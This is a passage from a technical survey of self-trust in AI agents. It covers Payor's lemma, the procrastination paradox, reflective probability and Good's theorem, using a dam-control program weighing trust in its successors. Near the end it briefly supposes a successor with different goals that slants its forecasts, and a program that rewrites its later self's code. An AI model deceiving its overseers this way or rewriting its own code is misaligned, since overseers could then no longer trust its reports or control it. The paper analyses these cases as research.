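*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Suppose each member cooperates if it proves that the group is trustworthy. Then the lemma's assumption holds, and everyone cooperates. Payor described the idea as looking at what your opponent is thinking, but assuming that whenever they check whether you cooperate, they find that you do. This stops the regress of each agent simulating the other.

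### The lemma with probabilities

Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, replaces □x with B(x), which means P(x) > c for a fixed c between 0 and 1. The lemma becomes "if T ⊢ B(B(x) → x) → x, then T ⊢ x". The proof needs only two rules:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ P(φ) = 1.
- If T ⊢ φ → ψ, then T ⊢ P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

The second rule takes the proof from step 1 to step 2, and the other steps are unchanged. The ordinary D2 would not have been enough. If P(φ → ψ) and P(φ) are both above c, it follows only that P(ψ) is above 2c − 1, so a threshold of 0.9 drops to 0.8. The threshold does not drop here because T has proved the implication in step 1 outright.

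Demski was unsure whether the two rules remain consistent once one adds the other laws of probability. Cieśliński and colleagues' later system appears to settle this, since it is consistent and its laws, together with Necessitation, yield both rules. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to derive the rules for Christiano and colleagues' function, assuming that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski objected in a comment that this assumption is false. The sentence H, which is equivalent to P(H) < 1, has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing somewhat confused but standing by some of its core intuitions.

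Kumar also applied the lemma to groups. Suppose E is "everyone cooperates" and each agent has its own threshold, say 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Each agent cooperates if its probability for "if P(E) > 0.9, then E" exceeds its threshold. The lemma then gives a proof of E. Kumar described this as a formal version of the strategy "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors".

Armstrong's counterexample undermines that description. Suppose one member is a program that provably defects. The others can then refute E, so they can prove that P(E) is 0. They can also prove "if P(E) > 0.9, then E", because its condition is false. They give this sentence probability 1, which exceeds every threshold, so they cooperate with a known defector. When a commenter raised a similar worry about Critch's agents, the reply was that Löb's theorem prevents those agents from ever proving that no proof of cooperation exists.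 Probabilistic agents don't have this protection.

The agents could instead cooperate exactly when P(E) > 0.5. That rule protects them from the defector, but it makes E a truth-teller, so universal cooperation and universal defection would both fit their beliefs. They would need some other reason to expect cooperation.

A commenter on Kumar's post proposed a version for unreliable agents. If each of three agents cooperates with probability above 0.9 when its condition is met, the probability that all three do is above 0.7. The agents can then prove that P(E) > 0.7, but not that E is true. As Demski pointed out, this makes actual cooperation likely only if the agents' probabilities are accurate, so the lemma here depends on trust in their beliefs and does not establish it.

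Demski wrote in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to work on tiling, that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and relied on less suspicious solutions. He still hoped to use Payor's lemma for cooperation between agents. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, he tried to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure, because Critch's strategy works only where someone has already defined what counts as cooperating. He had not yet found a version for probabilities.

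## Agents that put off a task forever

So far the difficulty has been to give an agent enough trust in its successors, but an agent can also have too much. Suppose the old program at the reservoir must at some time press a button that orders repairs to the dam, and it doesn't matter when. Each evening it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice the next evening. Fallenstein and Soares describe how such an agent could reason:

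1. If the program waits tonight, tomorrow's version will either press the button or wait.
2. Tomorrow's version will wait only if it has found an argument that a later version will press.
3. Its arguments are reliable, so in that case a later version will press.
4. Either way, some version will press the button, so the program can wait tonight.

Every later version is in the same position, so every version waits and the dam is never repaired. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Pressing on the first evening would achieve the goal completely, and the program fails only because it believes something false. The paradox therefore differs from puzzles in which no choice is best because an agent can always do better by waiting longer.

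The suggester design turns this reasoning into a formal proof. Pressing is the default action and is worth 1, while waiting is worth whatever the next version's choice is worth. The suggester may propose waiting if it can prove that waiting is worth at least 1. The next version will either press, which is worth 1, or act on a proof that its own choice is worth at least 1. Given the soundness schema, that choice is then worth at least 1, so waiting is too. But this argument has an inductive step and no base case. If every version waits, the value of waiting is defined only as equal to itself, and 0 satisfies that definition as well as 1 does.

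### The opposite failure

An agent that uses ZFC without the soundness schema cannot complete step 3. Its suggester finds no proof that waiting is good enough, so the agent takes the default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. The agent's lack of trust stops it from approving harmless rewrites, but also leads it to repair the dam. A good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

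The paradox arises even in an endless chain of consistent theories, each of which trusts the next, so the inconsistency of a single theory that proves its own soundness schema can't fully explain it. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. If every theory in a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, ... extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all the theories have only non-standard models.

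The standard model of arithmetic contains only the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A non-standard model also satisfies the axioms of PA but has extra elements. Wolfram Science's *Non-standard arithmetic* explains that the axioms force these elements to be larger than every ordinary number, and dates the discussion of such models to Thoralf Skolem's work in 1933. We can show that such models exist by adding to PA a new symbol c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these new axioms, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies those. So no proof reaches a contradiction, and the enlarged theory has a model, in which c is larger than every ordinary number.

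The button gives a proof of the theorem. Let version n of the program reason in Tₙ, and let Eₙ be the sentence "some version after n presses the button". Version n waits if Tₙ proves Eₙ, and otherwise presses. (The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write this rule, which refers to sentences about the rule itself, provided that arithmetic can define the sequence of theories.)

1. Tₙ proves that version n + 1 either presses or has a proof of Eₙ₊₁ in Tₙ₊₁.
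2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so it proves that Eₙ₊₁ is true in the second case.
3. In both cases some version after n presses, so Tₙ proves Eₙ.
4. This holds for every n, so every version waits.

Each theory has thus proved a falsehood about the ordinary numbers, so the ordinary numbers cannot be a model of it. The theories also prove that each particular version waits, since a finite calculation can confirm that, say, T₁₀₀ proves E₁₀₀. So T₀ proves that some version presses, but also proves that version 1 does not, that version 2 does not, and so on for every ordinary number. This is ω-inconsistency, the defect that Cieśliński and colleagues found in their countably additive system. T₀ can still be consistent, because a single proof can rule out only finitely many versions. In a non-standard model of T₀, the number of the version that presses is one of the extra elements, so that version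 comes after every ordinary evening.

Fallenstein's sound chain avoids this by giving each theory less trust. Each theory Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify this condition for any particular n by calculation, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, so the argument that shows the obvious sequence is inconsistent doesn't apply to this chain. The theories also stop losing strength by one common measure, because from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal. Logicians use these infinite numbers to compare how much theories can prove.

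Step 2 now fails for the button, because knowing that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent is not enough to accept a claim that something will eventually happen. If a version in this chain did find a proof of Eₙ by another route, it could safely wait, because a sound theory proves Eₙ only if a later version presses the button.

### Probability and the button

Christiano and colleagues tried to get around the Löbian obstacle with a probability function, but Fallenstein and Soares note that this function is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. They cite Fallenstein's technical report *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI (2014) announced together with their paper.

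The reflection schema alone is enough to produce the paradox. Suppose every version uses the same coherent function ℙ, which satisfies the schema, and version n presses if and only if it gives Eₙ a probability below 0.99. Then, in the agent's language, "version n presses" is equivalent to P(Eₙ) < 0.99.

1. Suppose ℙ(Eₙ₊₁) < 0.99. By the schema, the agent is certain that P(Eₙ₊₁) < 0.99, so it is certain that version n + 1 presses. Therefore ℙ(Eₙ) = 1.
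2. Suppose instead that ℙ(Eₙ₊₁) ≥ 0.99. Since Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ, ℙ(Eₙ) ≥ 0.99 too.
3. So ℙ(Eₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n, and no version ever presses.

The argument works for every threshold up to and including 1. With a threshold of 1, every version is certain that a later one will press the button. An agent that maximises its expected utility is then indifferent between pressing and waiting, and it waits forever if it breaks ties in favour of waiting.

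The earlier falsehoods that this function accepts about itself, such as the sentence H, were off by an infinitesimal amount and seemed harmless, but this one leaves the dam unrepaired. The agent assigns a probability of at least 99% to an event that never happens, and nothing it observes on any evening refutes this belief, because Eₙ includes no deadline for the event.

Researchers looked for a change to the schema that would block the argument. In the discussion of *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, a commenter said the idea of adding a small margin ε came from an attempt to break Fallenstein's proof. With the margin, the schema would make the agent certain only that P(φ) is between a − ε and b + ε wherever it now makes the agent certain that P(φ) is between a and b. Step 1 would then work only if ℙ(Eₙ₊₁)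 were below 0.99 − ε, and the guarantee in step 3 would drop from 0.99 to 0.99 − ε. A version of the agent whose probability fell between 0.99 − ε and 0.99 would press. But nothing would force any version's probability into that range, so the margin would make a solution possible without guaranteeing one.

Reflective oracles have the same weakness. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, agent i must press a button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1. Otherwise, agent i may do anything. A program Bᵢ is meant to indicate whether agent i or a later agent presses the button. It outputs 1 if agent i does, and otherwise uses the oracle to draw an answer with the same probabilities as Bᵢ₊₁.

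If Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability below 1, then so does Bᵢ₊₁, since Bᵢ falls back on its answer. Agent i must therefore press, which makes Bᵢ output 1 for certain, a contradiction. So every Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability 1, and no agent has to press. An oracle can consistently report that each agent waits and that the button gets pressed. The source of the error is slightly different from the case of Eₙ, which is a plain statement that some later version presses. Here each Bᵢ is defined through the next one, so their reports can all agree even if no agent ever presses.

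### Certain that a number exists, but not which

The agent believes that some version of itself will press the button, even though no named version does. More generally, every coherent function that satisfies the reflection schema gives probability 0 to the standard model. The sentence H, which is equivalent to P(H) < 1, is enough to prove this.

1. The schema forces ℙ(H) = 1, so the agent is certain that P(H) < 1.
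2. Any number below 1 is also below 1 − 1/k for some whole number k, so the agent is certain that P(H) < 1 − 1/k for some k.
3. Since ℙ(H) = 1, the schema makes the agent certain that P(H) > 1 − 1/10, that P(H) > 1 − 1/1,000, and so on for every named k. It is therefore certain that k is not 10, or 1,000, or any other number one could name.
4. Draw a complete theory at random, with the probabilities that ℙ gives. For each named k, the chance that the theory contains "P(H) < 1 − 1/k" is 0. Countable additivity says that countably many events of probability 0 have a combined probability of 0. So, with probability 1, the theory contains none of these sentences, although it does contain the claim that some k makes one of them true.

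Such a theory can be true only in a non-standard model, where k is larger than every ordinary number and P(H) is less than 1 by the infinitesimal 1/k.

A condition due to the logician Haim Gaifman would rule out this pattern of belief, but no function that satisfies the reflection schema can satisfy the condition for every sentence, because H already breaks it. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) discusses the condition, which for whole numbers amounts to the limit law in Cieśliński and colleagues' countably additive system. It requires the chance that the program presses on some evening to be the limit, as n grows, of the chance that it presses on one of the first n evenings. If the program is certain that each named version waits, that limit is 0, so it would also have to assign a chance of 0 to pressing on any evening at all.

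Cieśliński and colleagues' system includes the law but not the schema, and every sentence it proves that doesn't mention probability is true. This guarantee doesn't cover sentences about whether a version of the agent presses the button, because that depends on the version's probabilities.

### Giving up countable additivity

Only step 4 above uses countable additivity, so another response is to require only finite additivity. Under a finitely additive measure, the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, but this may fail for infinitely many events. Such a measure permits a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, in which each ticket has probability 0 of winning but some ticket is certain to win. Countable additivity rules this out because the zeros would have to add up to 1.

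The repair goes as follows. Call a complete theory standard if it is about the ordinary numbers and its statements about P match some definite assignment of values. Let N be the set of all standard theories, and let N_φ be the set of those that contain φ. Take a coherent function ℙ that satisfies the schema and gives probability 1 to every sentence on which all the theories in N agree. Then define a measure μ by

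μ(N_φ) = ℙ(φ).

If φ and ψ belong to the same standard theories, every standard theory contains "φ if and only if ψ", so ℙ gives them equal probability and the definition is consistent. The measure μ is finitely additive and satisfies a version of the schema. It gives weight only to theories about the ordinary numbers, so it excludes non-standard models.

The repair does not help the program with the dam, because μ copies the probabilities that ℙ gives to sentences. Steps 1 to 3 of the button argument still apply, and every version waits. The difference is that μ spreads the probability of a press over ordinary evenings instead of placing the press on an infinitely late one. The construction also has to start from every truth of arithmetic, and no program can list them all.

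*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* raises another problem with finite additivity. It proves that no program can compute a probability measure that is finitely but not countably additive on a countably generated space, one whose events can all be built from a countable list. It concludes that bounded agents cannot have such credences and that countable additivity is the right norm for them. This matters little for Christiano and colleagues' agent, since no program can compute the original function ℙ either, but it makes finite additivity a poor basis for a program that someone could run.

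*Infinitesimally False* instead accepts the infinitesimals. It starts from a theory of truth that allows values between true and false. The philosopher Hartry Field praised this theory but discarded it because Greg Restall had shown that a version with quantifiers is ω-inconsistent. The paper adds truth values that lie between the real numbers. This might describe a sentence like H more accurately, but even an exact description of an infinitely late press would not get the button pressed.

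### "Never misbehaves" and "eventually done"

How far an agent can trust a successor to achieve a goal depends partly on how "for every" and "there is" appear in the goal. We assume that a program can check what any particular successor does on any particular day.

- "No successor ever misbehaves" has the form "for every n, F(n)", where F is the part a program can check. Logicians call this a Π₁ statement. A single counterexample refutes it, but no finite number of good successors proves it.
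- "The dam is eventually repaired" has the form "there is a day t such that F(t)", which makes it a Σ₁ statement. The repair itself proves it, but no finite delay refutes it.
- "Each task is eventually done" has the form "for every task k, there is a day t such that F(k, t)". This is a Π₂ statement, with two alternating quantifiers, and neither a finished task nor a delayed one settles it.

An agent that cannot prove a Π₁ statement might still learn to believe it. If thousands of successors behave well, it seems reasonable for the agent to grow more confident that all of them will, and to approach certainty if none ever fails. In July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a drawback to learning this way. The title of their report, which MIRI released in December 2014, states the result: *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve true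 Π2 sentences*.

Suppose a program gives each sentence φ a probability Pₜ(φ) on day t, and that these probabilities settle down to a limit for every sentence. Suppose also that the limits are coherent and that every true Π₁ statement has the limit 1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S equivalent to

for every day n, there is a later day t with Pₜ(S) < 0.01.

Since a program can calculate Pₜ(S), S is a Π₂ statement.

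1. Suppose S is false. Then there is a day n after which the probability of S is never below 0.01.
2. For that n, "the probability of S is at least 0.01 on every day after n" is a true Π₁ statement, so its probability approaches 1.
3. This statement implies that S is false, so the probability of S approaches 0. That contradicts step 1.
4. So S is true. Its probability therefore drops below 0.01 again and again, and the limit can be no higher than 0.01.

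One can replace 0.01 with any smaller positive number, so some true Π₂ statements have limits as close to 0 as one likes.

The theorem allows the old program to approach certainty that "no successor ever misbehaves" whenever that claim is true. This guarantee applies only in the limit, so the program can't use it to decide how much good behaviour to see before handing over the gates. A program that learns in this way must be badly wrong about some true claims of the same form as "each task is eventually done". The theorem doesn't show that the claim about repairing dams is one of them. S is an artificial sentence about the program's own probabilities, and the program might still judge every ordinary maintenance schedule sensibly.

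The program could avoid the theorem by never becoming certain of universal claims. For instance, it might always assign a 5% probability to some successor misbehaving, but then it would never fully trust even a line of successors that had no faults.

The dam goes unrepaired because the program is confident of a Σ₁ claim that is false. The theorem concerns the opposite error, in which the program rejects the true claim S. Confidence about misbehaviour doesn't prevent either error. A successor that never touches the button may never misbehave in a way that a daily check would find.

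### Deadlines and discounting

Some readers of the oracle version doubted that the paradox matters. One pointed out that nobody can pass a task along forever in real life, and that many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems. If the program has only 1,000 evenings, version 1,000 has no later version to rely on, so it presses. Version 999 can then wait with good reason, and so can every version before it. A deadline written into the program has the same effect even if the reservoir lasts forever, because the versions can put off the task only until that evening.

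This works only if there is a deadline. The versions may leave the repair until the last possible evening, but a goal such as "keep every part of the dam in repair for as long as it stands" has no last evening. The reply to the doubters was that a person sees at once, even in the infinite case, that somebody has to press the button. A formal account of trust that misses this leaves out part of how people reason. The button example also shows that an endless line of agents cannot safely have complete trust in each successor's proofs, which is the property researchers wanted in order to solve the problem of delegation.

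Discounting removes the incentive to wait. If a press n evenings from now is worth 0.9ⁿ, pressing tonight is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the program presses tonight. It may still believe in an infinitely late press, but that press is worth less than any positive fraction, so the belief doesn't affect its choice. A discounting program can still wait for a good reason, such as contractors being cheaper next month. As long as the price can fall only so far, the discount eventually outweighs any further saving.

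Another advantage of discounted goals is that the sound chain of theories can handle them, as Fallenstein and Soares showed. For reflective oracles, Fallenstein suggested the more general requirement that sufficiently late actions make only a small difference to total utility, but this was a proposal for a proof, not a finished result.

The requirement changes what the agent wants. It implies that whatever happens after some finite time hardly matters, which doesn't fit some goals. The discussion of the oracle version raises the question of whether a wonderful human civilisation could last for any finite time, die out, and be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who thinks no finite time is long enough cannot give an agent that preference and also use discounting to make it press the button.

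## When to leave a decision to a later self

An agent can expect its later self to have better beliefs and still be unsure whether to let that self decide. Suppose the old program at the reservoir has to bet on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, winning 10 if it is right and losing 10 if it is wrong. It has not computed the digit and gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so betting now has an expected value of 0. It could instead leave the bet to a later self that has had more time to think.

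If the program expects the later self to be right 90% of the time, leaving the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, minus the cost of waiting. If it expects the later self to be right only 40% of the time, leaving the bet is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and the program would do better to bet now, even at random. With a waiting cost of 1, leaving the bet is better than betting at random now only if the program expects the later self to be right more than 55% of the time.

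### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it properly. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms restates the proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

An agent has to choose one of the acts A₁, A₂, ... without knowing which of the states K₁, K₂, ... is actual. It can choose now, or it can first observe which of the results e₁, e₂, ... occurs. Let U(Aⱼ, Kᵢ) be the utility of act Aⱼ in state Kᵢ, and let

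g(k, j) = Σᵢ Pr(Kᵢ) Pr(eₖ | Kᵢ) U(Aⱼ, Kᵢ).

This is the part of Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is eₖ.

1. An agent that chooses now must take the same act whatever the result would have been. Its best act is worth maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).
2. An agent that observes first can take a different act after each result. By Bayes' theorem, the best act after eₖ is the one with the largest g(k, j), so observing first is worth Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j).
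3. Let A* be the best act in step 1. For each result, the best act for that result contributes at least as much as A* does. Adding up over all the results, the total in step 2 is at least the total in step 1.

The totals are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result. In the digit bet, the results are the two answers that the later self, which is right 90% of the time, might reach. Betting on odd contributes 0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 4 when the later self answers "odd", and −4 when it answers "even". Betting on even does the reverse. Each bet is worth 0 overall, but taking the better bet after each answer is worth 4 + 4 = 8.

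The later self that is right 40% of the time loses because it believes its own answers, so leaving the bet to it is worth less than betting now. This does not contradict the theorem, because an agent that used those answers properly would bet against them and expect to gain 2.

Skyrms lists the assumptions that exclude cases like this. The agent must be certain that it will conditionalise, which means that its new credence in any claim will be its old credence conditional on the evidence. It must also be certain that it will then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Finally, observing must not change the situation. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses it up. Similarly, a program that spends the night calculating how far to open the gates may find that the water has already come over the dam. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to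 Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion, as people usually state it, clearly false.

The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates acts. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if a predictor predicted that you would take the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theory values an act by what it indicates about the world, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Suppose the predictor first offers a free look inside, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. A follower of the theory expects that he would take both boxes after looking, whatever he saw. That would indicate that the opaque box is empty, so he declines the free information.

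### Learning by thought alone

The later self's advantage in the digit bet is that it has thought for longer, while Good's proof is about observing the result of an experiment. Good himself used the name "dynamic probability" for beliefs that change through thought alone. Skyrms shows that the theorem covers such changes if the agent regards them as learning, and the condition he uses is a form of van Fraassen's Reflection. Let Cr₀ be the agent's present credences and Cr₁ its later ones. Reflection requires that, for every claim A and number r,

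Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Skyrms's version requires that an agent's present credences, conditional on its later credences lying within certain ranges, lie within those ranges too. It follows that the agent's present credence in a claim equals the average of the credences it might later have, weighted by how likely it thinks it is to have each one.

Suppose the later self will give "odd" a credence of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the program finds these equally likely. Their average is 0.5, the program's present credence. At a credence of p in "odd", the better of the two bets is worth 10 × |2p − 1|, which is 0 at 0.5 and 8 at both 0.9 and 0.1. So the program expects 8 from leaving the bet to its later self and 0 from betting now. The graph of the bet's value against p is a V, which is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. In any decision, the value of the best act is a convex function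 of the agent's credences, and the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at the average point. The argument doesn't depend on how the later self reaches its credences. If Reflection holds, an agent that trusts its later self's beliefs has a reason to let it decide, as long as the later self wants the same things and waiting does no harm.

Van Fraassen first defended Reflection in 1984 with a Dutch book argument. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he no longer wanted to rely on bets and argued instead from the job of a weather forecaster. At 6 p.m. the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, but his own manual implies that his 8 a.m. forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. The evening forecast is defective whether or not anyone bets on it. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion should lie within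 the range of opinions they may come to have.

### Ulysses and other counterexamples

Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them, so he had himself tied to the mast. According to van Fraassen, most of his critics' examples resembled this story, in that the agent foresees a period when its judgment will fail. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types, including these:

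- **Future irrationality.** A drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows that she is about to take it should not now become 99% confident that she can fly.
- **Memory loss.** You are eating spaghetti and expect to forget this. Later you will remember only that you have spaghetti for one dinner in ten, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 10%. It should be much higher now.
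- **Apparent memory loss.** Monks toss a coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories with memories of the mountains. You are on the mountain road and can see it, but on arrival your credence that you came that way will be 1/2.

In the last example, your later self loses knowledge only because it cannot rule out that someone tampered with your memory, even though nobody did. A replacement program that could not verify its stored data would be in the same position.

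Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reports that van Fraassen handled unfavourable epistemic changes by saying that one's epistemic self then ceases to exist, which Spohn calls a strange recourse. Spohn instead limits Reflection, which tells an agent to defer to its later self, to favourable changes, and adds a principle that the later self should defer to the earlier one after unfavourable changes. For example, a program that discovers it has been running on faulty hardware should go back to the forecasts it stored before the fault. But Spohn leaves it to the agent to decide which of two epistemic positions is superior, and the old program needs help with that decision when it examines its replacement's code.

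### Correcting for expected error

Briggs keeps Reflection for an agent that is certain it will conditionalise on true evidence. For everyone else, Briggs gives a corrected principle, Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Here Dᵣ is how much the agent expects r to exceed the credence its evidence would support, averaged over the ways the agent might come to have credence r. Dᵣ is negative if the agent expects to be underconfident.

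One of Briggs's examples concerns Persi, a persuasive magician. You are 90% sure that he knows how a fair coin landed, and you expect to become certain of whatever he tells you. If he says "heads", the chance that he is right is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, because a guess is right half the time. So your credence in heads now, supposing that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95, and D₁ is 0.05.

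The principle also applies to the digit. Suppose the later self will give its answer a credence of 0.9 but will be right only 40% of the time. The program should subtract the expected error of 0.5 and give the answer a credence of 0.4. A later self that is unfit to decide can still be worth consulting, because the program can hear its answer, bet the other way and expect to win 2. If the program lets the later self bet, it expects to lose 2.

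Briggs points out that Distorted Reflection follows from the laws of probability alone, much as Bayes' theorem does. Every coherent agent therefore satisfies it, including one that is badly wrong about its successor, and the old program cannot use it to work out how large Dᵣ is. An expected error of zero is not always reassuring either, because the agent may expect large errors in both directions that cancel out.

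The remaining objection to violating Reflection is the Dutch book that van Fraassen used in 1984. Briggs answers it by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because no possible world makes both beliefs true. Believing that one holds both beliefs is only self-doubt, because in some possible worlds one does hold them. Bets that expose incoherence lose money in every possible world, whereas the bets against someone who violates Reflection lose only in the worlds where her beliefs lead her to accept them. Someone who violates Reflection suspects that she will fail to conditionalise, and Ulysses would be right to suspect this of himself. The old program is therefore not irrational merely because it expects its replacement to reason badly.

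### Dorst's principle

Reflection can fail even when nobody takes a drug or forgets anything. Dorst, in *Evidence*, considers experts who are unsure whether they are the expert. You and Imani have the same evidence, and the expert is whichever of you has judged it correctly. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you are 50% confident that she is. If you then learn that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert, Reflection requires you to be 50% confident too. But only you have that credence, so you must be the expert, and your credence that Imani is should drop to 0.

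The trouble comes from learning that the expert's credence is no higher than 50%. Dorst therefore keeps only the lower limit. In the form that applies to a later self, his principle, Trust, is

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where Cr₁ is based on at least as much evidence as Cr₀. The principle must also hold when both sets of credences are conditional on any further claim. In the example, learning that the expert is *at least* 50% confident in Imani tells you nothing, since that is true of both of you, and you stay at 50%. Trust still excludes the later self that gives its answers 0.9 and is right 40% of the time.

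Dorst connects this to Good's theorem through a condition he calls Value. An agent satisfies Value if, in every possible decision, it expects choosing by the better-informed credences to be at least as good as any option it could pick now. He proves that Value implies Trust, and that Trust implies Value when the agent is unsure what to think only because it is unsure what evidence it has. He conjectured that the two were equivalent in general.

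*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample to the conjecture. An agent gives three possible states the probabilities 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. It can do nothing, or take a gamble that pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert's credences depend on the state, but in every state the expert expects a profit and would take the gamble. The agent satisfies Trust about every claim and wants exactly what the expert wants. But by the agent's own credences the gamble is worth 4.93 − 1.68 − 3.51 = −0.26, so it expects to do worse by letting the expert choose than by doing nothing.

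Dorst and colleagues repair the principle by extending it from claims to quantities. Total Trust requires that, for any quantity X and threshold t, the agent's estimate of X is at least t on the supposition that the expert's estimate is at least t. They prove that Total Trust is equivalent to Value and describe it as being willing to give the expert power of attorney. The gamble violates Total Trust because the expert always estimates its payoff at 0.3 or more, while the agent's estimate is negative.

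An agent can hand over a single decision without Value, which covers every possible decision. Suppose the later self assigns its answers probability 0.9 but is right 75% of the time. This violates Trust, but leaving it the digit bet is still worth 5. The overconfidence does harm when a wrong answer loses much more than a right one gains, as seems to be the case in decisions about floodgates. If the bet won 10 or lost 50 and the later self could decline it, the later self would value it at 9 − 5 = 4 and accept, while the program would value it at 7.5 − 12.5 = −5.

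### Where a logically uncertain agent falls short

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about self-trust for their logical inductors, which are programs that revise their probabilities for sentences every day as they compute. The theorem has the same one-sided form as Trust. It says that a logical inductor's present credence in a claim, conditional on its credence being above t on some later day, is at least about t. But the theorem holds only in the limit, for sequences of claims that an efficient program can list, and with a slightly blurred threshold, so that a later credence barely above t counts only in part. Trust is exact and applies to every claim at once, and the theorems that connect it to decisions assume both properties.

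The blurring is needed because the self-referential sentences that rule out exact self-knowledge also rule out exact Trust. Suppose S is equivalent to "tomorrow's credence in S will be below 1/2". If tomorrow's credence is at least 1/2, then S is false, but Trust requires a credence in S of at least 1/2 on that same supposition. Sentences like S also violate Good's assumption that learning does not affect the state of the world, because the later credence determines whether S is true.

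A more basic problem is that a coherent agent already gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 0 or 1, so computing the digit has no value under a strict application of Good's theorem. The calculation that gave 8 treated an odd digit and an even digit as two possible states, although one of them is impossible. This does no harm with a single digit, but for claims with many logical connections, the program would have to know which combinations are consistent, and that is part of what it hasn't worked out. Dorst's models have the same limitation, because their agents may be unsure what their evidence supports but always know what follows logically from what.

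A program that learns by finding proofs also cannot be certain that its new credences will match its old conditional ones. Skyrms's version of the theorem doesn't require this certainty, but it does require Reflection about mathematics, which needs a separate defence. Spohn limits his principle to empirical matters and thinks the formal sciences need different methods.

Dorst says that one should always prefer to use evidence when the computation required, the risk of misusing the evidence and its effect on the agent's values are all small enough. The old program can get the evidence it lacks only by computing, so the amount of computation always matters. If waiting lowers the payoff by 9, even the later self that is right 90% of the time is not worth waiting for.

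### A successor with other goals

Good's proof uses one utility function throughout, so in step 2 the later self picks the act that is best by the agent's own standards. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a compulsive loser. The loser conditionalises correctly on the evidence and his beliefs satisfy Reflection, but he then chooses the act with the lowest expected utility.

Suppose a successor is right about the digit 90% of the time but wants the old program to lose. It will bet against its own answer, so leaving the bet to it has an expected value of −8. The expected loss grows as the successor's beliefs become more accurate, from 2 if it is right 60% of the time to 10 if it is always right.

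The replacement that maximises income from hydroelectric power is a milder case. On most evenings it may set the gates much as the old program would, but the two will disagree when heavy rain is coming and electricity prices favour a full reservoir. Adopting its forecasts while keeping control of the gates is safe only if the forecasts are honest, and the replacement will choose what to report with its own goal in view.

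An agent's values can also change. Van Fraassen imagines a boy, Pierino, who values one block as much as three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. He trades three marbles for one block now, and a year later he trades nine blocks to get the three marbles back. Each trade seems fair to him when he makes it, but together they leave him with eight fewer blocks. He may have been right about all the facts, so no principle about credences would have prevented the loss. An agent that leaves decisions to its successors needs separate grounds for expecting them to keep its goals.

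## Expected-utility agents that decline to modify themselves

An agent that doubts its later self could change it. The old program at the reservoir, for example, could rewrite the code that will set the gates tomorrow. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to do this, which is how they define trusting its later self. Armstrong had argued only that Löb's theorem does not rule out such trust. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier forum post, had listed conditions under which expected-utility maximisers tile, but its author warned that the proof might have serious problems. Demski and his co-authors call their own theorems mathematical sketches.

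### Deciding as if in advance

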